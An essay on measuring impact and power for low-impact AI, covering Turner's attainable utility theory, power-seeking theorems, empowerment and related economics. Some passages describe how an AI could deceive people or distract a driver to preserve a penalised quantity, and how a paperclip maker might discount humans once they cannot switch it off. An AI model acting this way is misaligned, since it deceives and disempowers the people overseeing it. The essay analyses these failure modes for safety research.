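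Kaj Sotala, another commenter, thought that when an ontology stops working, people revise it by considering what they want. American law once gave landowners everything above their land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards", which caused no problems until there were aeroplanes. Congress then made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1946. Sotala guessed that the law changed because a plane flying high enough does the landowner no harm, and because flying would be nearly impossible if pilots needed permission from every owner below.

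Turner liked the idea but did not see how someone could check a new worldview against her values when a crisis had left them undefined. Sotala answered that most crises do not affect a person's core values, which he took to be feelings such as being loved or safe. This is hard to reconcile with Turner's explanation, because a person whose core values survive a crisis still has something to attain, so her uncertainty about what is a big deal must have another source.

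### Stars that nobody can reach

Turner then asks readers to imagine that stars we can never reach are rearranged. The state of the world changes hugely, but the change doesn't matter to us. So a large change of state is not enough for impact, and a distance between states that ranks this rearrangement above a nuclear war must be measuring something other than impact.

In Sotala's more everyday version, a pile of money fifty steps away is about as good for its owner on her left as on her right, because she can easily walk over and get it. If the money is on the moon, she can't get it, so moving it to Alpha Centauri changes nothing for her. She can use one concept, "within reach", for all the nearby positions and another, "unreachable", for all the distant ones. A distance defined on those two concepts would give the right answers, but the concepts depend on what she can do.

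Ricardo Meneghin questioned the premise that jumbling the stars is a huge change. He granted that an infinitely powerful computer comparing complete descriptions of the universe might find the two arrangements further apart than a world where a relative is alive and one where that relative has died. But agents use internal representations, and Meneghin expected the representation of any useful agent to match people's intuitions about what matters. Such an agent gives no weight to the air molecules it displaces as it moves, because they don't affect its utility. If an AI considers humans so important that it may need to kill them to reach its goals, its representation must give humans a lot of weight. Meneghin thought this provided a useful impact measure without extra work.

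He is right that whether an impact is "huge" depends on how the world is described, and nobody has to choose a description in which each star counts as much as a city. But his remedy is already agent-relative, with the machine as the agent, because it weights each thing by how much it affects the machine's utility. A machine that makes paperclips might represent people in detail while they could still switch it off, and barely at all once they could not. It would then give people the least weight when they most needed protection. There is also no reason for it to represent a pension or a friendship. Krakovna's hope that values could enter through the representation of the world is easier to defend, because she had designers and human feedback in mind as the source of those values.

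Turner's remaining argument is that people eventually explain the importance of preserving objects, or access to certain states, by what those things mean to them, but can give no further reason why it matters whether they can get what they want. He adds that if the agent-relative theory had come first and explained all these intuitions, nobody would have thought of adding world states to it. He also considers weighting reachable states by how much people care about them to be just a more complicated version of his own theory.

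Even if Turner is right about the reasons, a measure doesn't have to refer to them. Speed limits exist because crashes hurt people, but police enforce them by measuring speed. A designer could agree that objects matter only because of what they mean to people and still choose to count objects, as Turner had in 2018. Turner grants that nobody had proposed state-based theories to explain intuition. His arguments bear on that descriptive question, where they are strong against any distance whose features and weights don't refer to an agent.

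### What the view amounts to

On this view, an event is a big deal to you if it changes your ability to get what you want. Physical change is necessary for an event to feel impactful, but it is not sufficient. Turner compares a judgement of impact to a calculator's output, which depends on the machine's physical state even though the sum is not about that state.

Under this view, the three events in the invented world rank differently. Suppose the candidate cares equally about her 16 goals, of which she can achieve 4. The oath puts 12 more within reach, so her attainable utility rises by 12/16, or 0.75. The war takes away 3 of the original 4, a fall of 3/16, or about 0.19. The stars score 0. The oath therefore has four times as much impact on her as the war, mainly because she has few options to lose as a candidate. A war that broke out after she took office would take away 15 goals, or 0.94.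 These figures only restate the other column of the stipulated table, but they show how the politician in the opening example could be right about what the oath means to her.

In *The Gears of Impact*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), notes that people seem to use a prediction of how they will actually act, rather than V\*, the value they could get under the best possible policy. The feeling of impact then corresponds to what reinforcement-learning researchers call *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the value an agent predicted and its estimate after seeing what happened. A perfect planner in a predictable world would never have such a gap, which raises a difficulty about baselines. Nobody knows how to formalise the way people predict their own later decisions, and Turner leaves it as a black box.

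### Is it true of people?

By the end of the series, Turner was 95% confident that the theory describes how people feel impacted. Some readers questioned whether it made a substantive claim. One commenter on *Attainable Utility Theory*, the post that presents the definition, struggled to read the definition as anything but a tautology. Turner agreed that it was one and said he had wanted to point out something obvious that almost all earlier writing on impact had ignored.

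He conceded too much. No thought experiment could support a tautology, and 95% would be an odd figure to give for one. The claim is about what triggers a certain feeling, and two cases from the same discussion suggest that it could be false. In one, a passenger tells a taxi driver where to go. The address determines what the driver does for the next half hour, but no destination is better for the driver than another. A commenter, Slider, found this "very impactful", but Turner thought it felt only like learning something.

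The other case involves a planet of aliens who lived long ago and whom nobody could ever have affected. A person who judges that their joys and sufferings exactly cancel out learns that the planet was vaporised. Her expected utility and her best action stay the same. The commenter who proposed the case said it would still feel like a big deal, and suggested that the feeling is only a rough proxy for effects on what people value. Turner said it did not feel impactful to him at all. He added that he had defined the feeling by examples, so readers who looked for exceptions based on their own understanding of it would probably find some.

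That is candid, but it leaves little to test. About 20 people had read the first part of the series before he published it, and he reported that the intuitions worked for them. *Reframing Impact* began by asking readers whether its notion makes sense as a thing to call "impact", even if it was not what they first had in mind. The definition easily withstands the taxi and planet cases as a proposal for how to use the word, but as a claim about psychology it needs more evidence than its author and a small group of early readers could supply.

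In a comment on the post about world states, Daniel Filan questioned the method of analysing the English word "impact". He thought that somebody who wants low-impact AI should start from situations in which an AI might do something undesirably high-impact, and generalise from what they have in common. Turner answered that his approach was mostly a matter of exposition. He said people's intuitions about impact turned out to be clear, and to lead to what one wants from such an AI, which is that it has no incentive to catastrophically reduce what people can attain. If the intuitions had been misleading, he would have worked from test cases. He also thought that discussions of test cases tend to mix up different concerns, because people start asking for whatever a generally safe agent would do.

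The reply is fair but limited. The thought experiments cannot justify a penalty by themselves, and Filan's dangerous cases are the way to test one.

### Could a machine use it?

Another commenter, riceissa, objected that an AI seems to need a detailed understanding of human values and of the ontology people use before it can judge impact in Turner's sense, whereas a change of state looks easier to calculate. An AI without that understanding would either do nothing or make many mistakes. If the AI did have it, riceissa could not see what the theory would add to safety, since the AI would already know what people value.

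Matthew Barnett replied that maximising a slightly wrong utility function might be catastrophic, but using slightly wrong functions to measure impact probably would not be. For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step the vase from the earlier example spends on the shelf, with γ = 0.9. It can attain 9 while the vase is on the table and 0 once the vase is broken. A penalty for changing that attainable utility will protect the vase even if the owner wanted it on the table. But the wrong goal must overlap with the right one. A robot rewarded for every step the vase is broken can attain 9 while the vase is on the table and 10 once it is broken, so the same penalty applied to this goal would hardly discourage breakage.

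Turner answered that the theory describes why people find things impactful, and that he had not yet proposed anything to build. He then asked riceissa whether goal-directed AIs would also have an incentive to catastrophically affect Pebblehoarders. If they would, the incentive cannot depend on what the victims value, and a designer might be able to remove it without learning anyone's values. The suggestion is promising, but a designer who follows it measures something about the AI instead of people's attainable utility, and hopes that their attainable utility stays safe as a result.

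John Wentworth raises an objection that would remain even if the AI knew exactly what people want. An agent that maximises expected utility maximises E[u(X)], where u is its utility function and X stands for variables in its own model of the world. Nothing guarantees that those variables match anything real. Some people sincerely believe in ghosts, for example, and may want the ghosts to be happy. If an AI preserves these people's attainable E[u(X)], it can succeed by deception, since it only has to ensure that they can still become convinced that many ghosts are happy. If it instead preserves their attainable u(X), someone must explain which real actions make non-existent ghosts happier.

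Turner accepted this and added another example. A man is about to drive off a cliff, and will realise it if he keeps thinking. The realisation would lower his estimate of what he can attain, so an AI built to keep that estimate from falling would distract him. Turner concluded that the formal definitions are not good enough to use as a machine's explicit objective. Attainable utility preservation is meant to avoid the problem by penalising behaviour that catastrophically disempowers people, without modelling their beliefs about their prospects.

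A state-based measure has an advantage here, because a distance that includes the positions of the car and the cliff edge does not improve when the driver stops paying attention.

### Attainable utility as a distance between states

The contrast between the two families becomes less clear in the mathematics. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral dissertation, defines the *attainable-utility distance* between two states as the average difference in how well an agent could do from each of them:

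d(s, s′) = average over goals R of |V\*_R(s) − V\*_R(s′)|

Each goal R is a reward function that gives every state a reward between 0 and 1, and V\*_R is the value under the best policy for that goal. The average is over a continuous probability distribution on such functions. Turner also defines the distance for actions that lead to one of several states by chance.

He proves that d is a metric, meaning a distance in the mathematical sense. It is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third state is never shorter than going directly. It is zero only when the two states are identical, because any two different states have different values for almost every reward function. So an agent-relative measure can also be a distance between world states.

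In this version of the robot and vase example from relative reachability, the robot can also leave the vase where it is. Each goal gives the three states independent random rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. The distance between "table" and "shelf" is then 1/3, because the robot has the same choices from both and only the immediate reward differs. The distance between "table" and "broken" is about 2.51. Turner proves more generally that the distance between two states is less than 1 if an agent can get from each to the other in a single step, while distances in general can approach 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10.

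If we replace the robot with a restorer, who can mend the vase and put it on the table or the shelf in a single step, the distance between "table" and "broken" falls to 0.33. The states and the distribution of goals are the same, and only the agent's abilities have changed. A distance based on features would be the same for both agents.

Under the metric, reshuffling the stars must score above 0, because only identical states have a distance of 0. This conflicts with Turner's intuition that the reshuffling does not matter at all. In the invented world, suppose that people can move between any two reachable states in one step, that γ = 0.99, and that every complete world state gets its own random reward. The reshuffling then scores about 0.33, and a war that leaves only 32 states within reach scores about 3. Relative reachability ranked the reshuffling above the war, because it counted every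 state with the old stars as a loss. The attainable-utility distance depends on the best state still within reach. For a typical random goal, the best of a million arrangements of the Earth under the new stars is about as good as the best of the million under the old stars.

Real people do not have random goals over complete world states. Someone who wants the vase intact and doesn't care where it stands can do equally well from "table" and "shelf", so the difference for her is 0 even though the states differ. For a person with fixed goals, the average in the formula reduces to a single difference. That difference is generally not a metric because it treats some different states as equivalent, as Turner's view of the stars implies it should.

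Turner also proves that in finite models without chance, attainable utilities and the dynamics (the rules for which states an agent can reach from which) can each be recovered from the other. In the vase example, a goal can reward the robot with 1 per step in one chosen state and nothing elsewhere. If the chosen state is "broken", the robot can attain 10 from "broken" and 9 from each of the other two states. The ratio of 9 to 10 gives γ and shows that the robot can break the vase in one step from either of those states. If the chosen state is "table", the robot can attain 10 from "table", 9 from "shelf" and 0 from "broken", so it cannot mend the vase. One such goal per state is enough to recover all the dynamics.

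The result holds only if one knows which reward function each set of values belongs to, since otherwise two different environments can fit the same values. It also fails when actions have chance outcomes. Suppose an agent can go left, go right, or toss a coin to decide. Tossing the coin is never better than choosing the better side, so nobody could infer the coin from the attainable utilities, which are the same with or without it.

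Even where the equivalence holds, it doesn't determine which measure to use. Two descriptions with the same information can produce different distances, as they did when a question about war was replaced by a question about whether two answers agreed. A designer has to choose features and weights for a feature distance, or a model of what an agent can do, a discount and a distribution over goals for an attainable-utility distance. Someone has to decide which goals count, though this choice matters less for some pairs of states than for others. Turner shows that if two states lead to the same futures after the first step, whatever the agent does, their distance is at most 1 for every distribution of goals with rewards between 0 and 1.

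A designer could calculate the attainable-utility distances for one agent in a small world and put them in a table. An auditor could then look up the distance between two states without considering goals. But the table would hold only for an agent with the same abilities, so the designer would have to recalculate it if the agent learned to mend vases.

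## Measuring how much power an agent has

An agent-relative definition of impact needs a way to assign a number to each option set, or at least to rank option sets. The candidate in the invented world, for example, can achieve 4 of her 16 goals before anything happens, all 16 in office, and 1 after a nuclear war. For simplicity, suppose that each goal is to bring about one particular outcome, that she can bring about any outcome open to her with certainty, and that the outcome still open after the war is one of the original four.

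By most measures of power, she gains power by taking office and loses it in the war. Which change is bigger depends on the measure, but an impact measure has to determine that.

### Counting the options

Welfare economists met this problem before AI safety researchers did, when they tried to compare how much freedom of choice people have. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) sets out three conditions for ranking option sets and proves that only ranking them by number of options meets all three. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) states the conditions exactly. They require that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, that two different options offer more freedom than either one alone, and that adding the same new option to two sets never changes which of them ranks higher.

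The proof is short for small sets. Since {a} ties with {c}, adding b to both shows that {a, b} ties with {b, c}. Since {b} ties with {d}, adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}, and the same steps work for any two pairs. Also, {a, b} ranks above {a}, so adding c to both puts {a, b, c} above {a, c}. Triples therefore rank above pairs, and the same argument extends to larger sets.

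By this rule, holding office ranks above being a candidate, which ranks above being in the war. The theorem determines only this order, and the number of options, its square and its logarithm all produce it. The candidate gains 12 options by taking the oath and loses 3 in the war, so by raw count the gain is four times the loss. But the three conditions give no reason to prefer the raw count to its logarithm.

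Counting also ignores what the options are. Suppose the 12 outcomes that the office adds are signings of the same bill with 12 different pens. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting "naive", and economists later tried to improve on it. Ryan describes a rule they proposed in 2000 that groups similar options and counts the groups, so the pens would add one group instead of 12 options. Another rule, from 1993, treats options as points in space and measures the range they span. A finance minister who can set a tax at 10% or 40% gains no range from being allowed to set it at 25%, but gains some from being allowed to set it at 50%. Somebody has to judge which options are alike for the first rule and where to place them in space for the second, much as somebody has to choose the features for a state distance.

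Another approach measures the quality of an agent's options. If an agent has one known goal, economists usually value an option set by its best member, the same idea as attainable utility. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a new graduate who could become a teacher or a civil engineer. If Jill is certain to prefer engineering, on this view she loses nothing when teaching is removed from her options. If she is unsure, she may lose something. One cautious rule ranks one set above another only if that ranking holds under every preference she might turn out to have. Foster points out that this rule compares the sets' best members when only one preference is possible, and reduces to set inclusion when every preference is possible.

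### When one option set contains another

Set inclusion ranks one option set above another if the first contains every option in the second and at least one more. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, applies this idea to agents whose actions have uncertain results. He represents a situation as a tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy the agent could follow produces a *lottery*, a probability distribution over final outcomes. The agent has more power in one situation than in another if the first offers every lottery in the second and at least one more.

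On this definition the war reduces the candidate's power, and the oath increases it if she keeps her original four options. But if one of the four was to live as a private person, and the office rules that out, inclusion cannot rank her old and new sets of options. She can now achieve 15 goals, but neither set contains the other. The same would be true if the office had given her a million new options. Tarsney mentions a quiet, private life as something agents may have to give up when they pursue power, and he accepts that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Foster sees the same problem in economics, where he finds inclusion severely incomplete and counting profoundly arbitrary.

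Tarsney's remedy is to ignore which outcome is which. If we swap the labels of "private life" and one of the new outcomes, the old four options fit inside the new fifteen, so the office ranks higher. This treats a private life as interchangeable with any other outcome, which the candidate might dispute.

Even the relaxed rule leaves some pairs unranked, and Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable if a ranking of power is supposed to predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In a version of his proof with four outcomes, an official chooses between two positions. One lets the official veto one outcome, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The other lets the official promote one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6. An official who likes three outcomes equally and hates the fourth, whom Tarsney calls "easy to please", scores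 1 with the veto and 5/6 with the promotion. An official who likes only one outcome, whom he calls "hard to please", scores 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the promotion. Both kinds of official are possible even if no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, so no ranking of the two positions predicts the choices of both.

### Averaging over goals

Turner's measure always yields a number, but only after somebody has chosen a distribution of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of an agent in state s as

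POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals R of (V\*_R(s) − R(s)).

V\*_R(s) is the attainable utility for goal R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't control which state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a discounted total into a typical reward per step, so POWER stays between 0 and 1 if the rewards do.

If the agent can reach any of k outcomes in one step and stay there, POWER is the average reward of the best of the k outcomes. Suppose each outcome has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. On average, k random points divide that interval into k + 1 equal parts, so the highest lies at k/(k + 1). POWER is therefore 1/2 for one outcome and 2/3 for two.

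The candidate's POWER is therefore 4/5, or 0.80, before anything happens. Taking office raises it by 0.14, to 16/17, or 0.94, while the war lowers it from 0.80 to 0.50, a change about twice as large. The gain from office is small because the best of four random options is usually fairly good already, and twelve more can improve on it only slightly.

Other reward distributions give other results. Suppose the candidate is hard to please, with a reward of 1 for one of the 16 outcomes, chosen at random, and 0 for the rest. Her POWER is then the share of goals she can achieve, and the changes are the same as for attainable utility earlier, +0.75 for the oath and −0.19 for the war. If she is easy to please, with a reward of 0 for one random outcome and 1 for the rest, she can already avoid the bad outcome with four options, so the oath doesn't change her POWER. The war lowers it by 1/16, or 0.06,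 because the one remaining outcome might be the one with a reward of 0.

The official with the veto shows how much this choice matters. The veto is better for the easy-to-please official, while the promotion is better for the hard-to-please one. With independent uniform rewards, the four outcomes are worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on average, from worst to best. Removing the worst and promoting the best both give an average of 0.6, so the two positions have equal POWER.

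### Power in bits

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure that doesn't depend on goals. They call it *empowerment* and define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states of the world. In this picture, the agent sends messages by acting, and an observer tries to read them from the result. The capacity is the most information, in bits, that the result could carry about the actions, across all the ways the agent could choose them.

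*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) explains that when each action's result is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results that the observer can tell apart. The candidate has 2 bits before anything happens, 4 in office and 0 after the war. The oath multiplies her options by four and the war divides them by four, so the two changes are equally big, at +2 and −2 bits.

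Uncertain results reduce empowerment. An agent with two reliable buttons that have different effects has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button works three times out of four and otherwise has the other's effect, its empowerment drops to 0.19 bits.

Empowerment does not involve goals, so it can be high even when the agent controls nothing that anyone wants. A minister who can no longer make any real decisions but can choose among 1,024 designs for the ministry's letterhead has 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 4 for the candidate in office.

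Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep the bits but bring goals back. They treat a goal as a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. Her capability for goal g, written C_g(s), is the discounted probability that she would attain g if she pursued it. Her power in state s is

I(s) = log₂ of the sum over all goals g of C_g(s)^ζ,

where ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1, for which they recommend 2. Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining the one she chooses has log₂ k bits, so the candidate's changes are again +2 and −2. If the office costs her a private life, she has log₂ 15 bits, and the gain is 1.91 instead of 2. Set inclusion gave no verdict in that case.

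Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven conditions on how to combine capabilities. One is that adding a goal nobody could reach must not change a person's power. The share of achievable goals fails this condition, since adding 16 unreachable goals to the candidate's list would halve both changes in her share.

A second condition rewards reliability. Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes provide log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The coin tosses offer a half chance of each of four outcomes, so they provide log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both choices would provide 1 bit.

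A third condition, additivity, produces the logarithm. It requires that if a person's life divides into two independent parts, her total power is the sum of her power in each. Someone with 4 possible jobs and 4 possible homes has 2 bits of power in each part, and 4 bits over the 16 combinations. This is an argument for using the logarithm, and Pattanaik and Xu's conditions provide no such argument for the raw count. But the logarithm also treats losing three quarters of one's options as exactly as big a change as multiplying them by four. A person left with only one option may disagree, and additivity gives her no independent reason to change her mind.

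Empowerment and capability-based power give the candidate the same score, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed in November 2026 that in general the relation runs in only one direction. They connect the two through *goal revelation*, the amount that an observer could learn about which goal a person is pursuing by watching what happens. Their result is a chain:

a floor that rises with capability-based power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information passed on by the person's actual behaviour ≤ empowerment.

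If a person would usually attain whichever goal she pursued, an observer could usually work out her goal from the outcome. Her goal affects the world only through her actions, so the outcome can't reveal more about the goal than her actions convey. Her actions can't convey more than the most informative behaviour would, which is the amount that empowerment measures. A person with a lot of capability-based power must therefore also have a lot of empowerment.

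The reverse does not hold at any step. The minister with the letterhead has high empowerment, but if none of her possible goals concerns letterheads, an observer learns nothing about her goals. Goal revelation can also be high when capability is zero. Suppose somebody rewires a lift so that each button leads to a different wrong floor, and the passengers don't know. An observer who knows the wiring can tell where each passenger wanted to go, but none of them gets there. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only capability-based power guarantees anything about the other two quantities. They also simulated random environments in which neither kind of failure could occur. The three quantities were correlated, but they were highest in the same state only about half the time.

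The table collects the results for the candidate.

| Measure | Before | In office | After the war | Change with the oath | Change with the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, hard to please (share of goals achievable) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.06 | +0.75 | −0.19 |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 | +0.14 | −0.30 |
| POWER, easy to please | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Empowerment, and capability-based power, in bits | 2 | 4 | 0 | +2 | −2 |

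In every row, the office ranks at least as high as the candidacy, and the candidacy at least as high as the war. But the oath is four times as big a change as the war in the first row, about half as big in the second, no change at all in the third, and equally big in the fourth. All four rows use the same option counts, so more information about what the candidate can do would not settle which change is bigger.

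### Which goals belong in the average

Turner gave a short talk on power in June 2020, which he published under the name TurnTrout. In the discussion afterwards, Habryka objected that averaging over a space of goals requires first deciding how much weight each part of the space gets. He suspected that Turner's notion of power appeared only under a very specific weighting. For example, if one sampled only strange goals that favour being unable to do things, agents with those goals would care only about shutting themselves off.

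Turner answered that in a system with finitely many states, one can use the maximum-entropy distribution, which requires the fewest assumptions, or at least draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. He thought this was neutral enough to recover the ordinary notion of power without much information about which goals are reasonable.

The second suggestion leaves a lot open, because distributions that treat all the outcomes alike can give different answers. Suppose each of the 16 outcomes independently has a reward of 1 with probability 1/16, and otherwise 0. The oath then adds 0.42 to the candidate's POWER and the war reduces it by 0.17. If the probability is 15/16 instead, the oath adds almost nothing and the war reduces POWER by 0.06. The maximum-entropy distribution gives a single answer, but it assumes that middling rewards are as common as extreme ones, which may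 be false of the candidate.

Turner and colleagues give a better reply in the formal paper. They accept that POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions, and that a distribution concentrated on rewarding shutdown gives shutdown the highest POWER. They then consider all the ways of exchanging rewards between states. Suppose one state offers a copy of everything that another offers, under some relabelling that swaps pairs of states. Then for every distribution that gives the second state more POWER, there is an exchanged version that gives the first state more. Turner and colleagues compare the exchanged versions to voters, with at least as many voting for the state with more options as for the other.

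This supports the claim that the candidate gains power with the oath and loses it in the war, and nobody has to choose a distribution. It does not show how large the changes are, because the vote only determines which state has more POWER. Turner and colleagues also note that counting votes gives every exchanged version the same weight, although some may be more likely than others.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) considers that weighting a serious flaw. He mainly asks whether power-seeking theorems can predict how AI systems will behave, but his objections also apply to measurement. People design reward functions with some care, so knowing that most rearrangements of the rewards would favour a certain action tells us little. He imagines an agent who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would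 favour one of the other actions over helping, but that gives us no reason to expect a decent agent not to help.

Nearly everyone wants food, safety and company, and hardly anyone cares how the rubble of a bombed city is arranged. A distribution based on goals people actually have, rather than on random rearrangements, would probably bring POWER closer to what people mean by power. But it would also make the measure depend on human values, which a measure of objective impact was supposed to avoid.

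Thorstad's other objection is about how to divide up the states. The theorems often represent shutdown as one state. He replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, doing harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorems' reasoning, most reward functions favor going there.

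Describing outcomes more finely can also raise the candidate's measured power. Suppose the war leaves her only one outcome, sheltering in a cellar with 20 different tins of food. If we divide that outcome by which tin she opens last, she has 20 outcomes, more than she would have in office. With independent rewards, her POWER is then 20/21, or about 0.95, and her power in bits is 4.32. Both measures are higher than they would be if she took office.

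Thorstad sympathises with the obvious response that the 20 outcomes are nearly the same and should have nearly the same reward, but he rightly points out that this replaces counting states with judging how agents value them. Heitzig and Potham's measure has the same problem, because it adds up capabilities over a list of goals, and including 20 goals about tins would give a strange result.

Tarsney concludes more generally from his proof that a notion of power based on first principles alone, with no information about how the agents got their goals, will either leave some situations unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. He makes a partial exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever her goals, so every distribution ranks it highest. The candidate in office has absolute power over her 16 outcomes,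 so she never does worse in office.

For an impact measure, the direction of a change is therefore more reliable than its size. A designer who needs the size could compute it under several distributions and look at the range. Across the three versions of POWER in the table, the size ranges from 0 to 0.75 for the oath and from 0.06 to 0.30 for the war. A threshold of 0.05 would flag the war under all three distributions and the oath under two.

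### Attainable by whom?

In his 2020 talk, TurnTrout described a man whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. Because brains are not secure systems, some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate every soldier who saw it. The best possible policy for nearly any goal would begin with those twitches and then pursue the goal. Attainable utility assumes the best possible policy, so the man's average attainable utility is high even though he seems to have almost no power.

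Turner proposed to replace the best possible policy with the policy that a learning algorithm of roughly human ability would produce, given the man's experience and a goal. The man's power is then the algorithm's average success over many goals. His power is low by this measure because the algorithm would not find the twitches.

The same correction applies to less extreme cases. Suppose 2 of the 16 goals open to the candidate in office depend on a parliamentary manoeuvre she would never think of. She can then achieve only 14, and an adviser who explained the manoeuvre would add the other 2 without changing any law. That seems right, since knowledge is a familiar source of power.

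Daniel Filan, also in the audience, doubted that one can always separate an agent from its goal. For example, a program trained to play Atari games has no obvious place where one could swap its goal for another. Turner agreed that this would matter to anyone who wanted to build the measure, but defended the measure as a way to understand what people mean by power. Ben Pace, another audience member, asked how to tell which plans a person could find. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's data or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answer.

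Pace's question is hard to answer exactly, but rough answers are often available. Records of what people have done in a given position are good evidence of what the next person could do. For example, no one is known to have escaped execution by twitching. Such records are weaker evidence about new situations, and about machines that may find plans no human would.

Heitzig and Potham account for limited ability by calculating each capability from a model of how the person would behave if she had the goal, rather than how she ought to behave. In the 2025 version, the modelled person acts partly from habit and partly from imperfect planning. Suppose the man facing the soldiers could achieve any of 16 goals with the right twitches, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the right ones for each goal. The squares of those capabilities add up to 0.000016. Heitzig and Potham also require every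 state to satisfy at least one goal, which adds 1, so his power is practically 0 bits. His empowerment would still be 4 bits, because empowerment assumes the most informative behaviour whether or not he could think of it.

A measure of power that relies on a model of the person is only as accurate as that model. If voters in the model never write to their representatives, the measure will show no loss of power when a law forbids them to. Measures based on the best possible policy avoid this mistake, though they exaggerate what people can do.

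Rob Miles asked how power could ever change over time. Someone locked in a box who already has a good plan for getting out seems to have as much power as she would have outside. Turner agreed that this was a big issue for measures based on optimal value, since an agent with consistent beliefs sees its power change only when something surprises it, such as a stranger opening the box. So the figure of 4 goals for the candidate makes sense only if it leaves out what she could do by winning the election.

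### Four requirements for a measure

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) is about an AI that can affect the world only by advising a person. Oberman needs to measure both the person's power and the AI's, and he starts by setting four requirements for a measure of power.

1. The measure must not depend on a distribution over goals.
2. It must capture the ability to make outcomes different, and not how good the available outcomes happen to be.
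3. It must give an adviser zero power if its messages have no effect, and the power of an agent acting directly if the person always obeys.
4. It must allow subtraction, so that a single number can express the gap between what the person could originally have attained and what she attains in fact.

According to Oberman, POWER fails the first two requirements. A simple example shows the second failure. Suppose a prisoner can choose between two bad meals, each with a random reward between 0 and 0.5. The guards then move her to a comfortable cell where she has no choices and her single outcome has a random reward between 0.5 and 1. Her POWER rises from 0.33 to 0.75, although she has lost her only choice. Oberman also holds that empowerment fails the fourth requirement. This makes sense, because a difference in empowerment is an amount of information, not a shortfall in anything the person wanted.

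He defines his own notion of power in two layers. The first is a form of set inclusion, in which one situation gives an agent at least as much power as another if the agent can bring about every pattern of future states and actions that it could bring about from the other. Equivalently, the agent can do at least as well for every possible goal. This leaves some pairs of situations unranked, such as being rich but unable to leave the house and being poor but able to go anywhere. The second layer ranks such pairs with a number, which requires extra information.

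Starting with the first layer is useful because any result proved there holds for every numerical measure that respects its ranking. If the candidate keeps all her earlier options in office, the first layer ranks all three of her situations, and we can establish that the war reduces her power without agreeing on a distribution. But the first layer only ranks situations, so measuring the size of a change still requires the second.

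To measure value impact instead of objective impact, Oberman uses the goal that the person had at the start. If the candidate's one goal is among the 12 that only the office makes achievable, the oath is worth 1 to her and the war is worth 0. If it is among the 3 that the war makes unachievable, the oath is worth 0 and the war is worth −1. This method doesn't need a distribution over goals, but somebody has to know what she wants.

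## Whose power counts, and how influence differs

So far, the figures for the oath and the war cover only the candidate. A citizen who watches the oath may gain nothing from it, and may lose a good deal if the new officeholder ignores the law. Calculating one figure for a whole group requires choosing which kind of power to count and how to combine the gains and losses.

### Power to, power over and influence

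The measures in the previous section concern *power to*, an agent's ability to bring about outcomes. Many political scientists instead define power as *power over* other people. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl (1957) held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* pairs this with Max Weber's older definition of powerful people as those likely to get their way even when others resist.

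An office usually brings both power to achieve one's own goals and power over other people, but a person can have one without the other. A hermit on a well-stocked island can do much of what he wants but commands nobody, while a prison guard commands people all day and may achieve few of his own goals by it. If impact is a change in "power to", one person's gain can leave everyone else as they were, whereas a gain in "power over" somebody always affects that second person too.

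Influence is the difference an agent actually makes. If a president never uses her veto and legislators never think about it, the veto gives her power without influence. But if legislators drop a bill because they expect her to veto it, she has influenced the outcome without using the veto. Her brother-in-law may hold no office and still have great influence if she always takes his advice. By Dahl's definition, he also has power over her.

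Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, though he accepts that distinguishing them is useful for other purposes. He insists on saying who influences whom, and about what. Commentators had long puzzled over strong states that failed to get their way with weak ones, and often blamed a lack of skill or will. Baldwin thinks many of them wrongly assumed that resources useful for one purpose would be useful for another. A state might have "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Nuclear weapons, for example, can deter an attack, but a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with them would be sure to lose.

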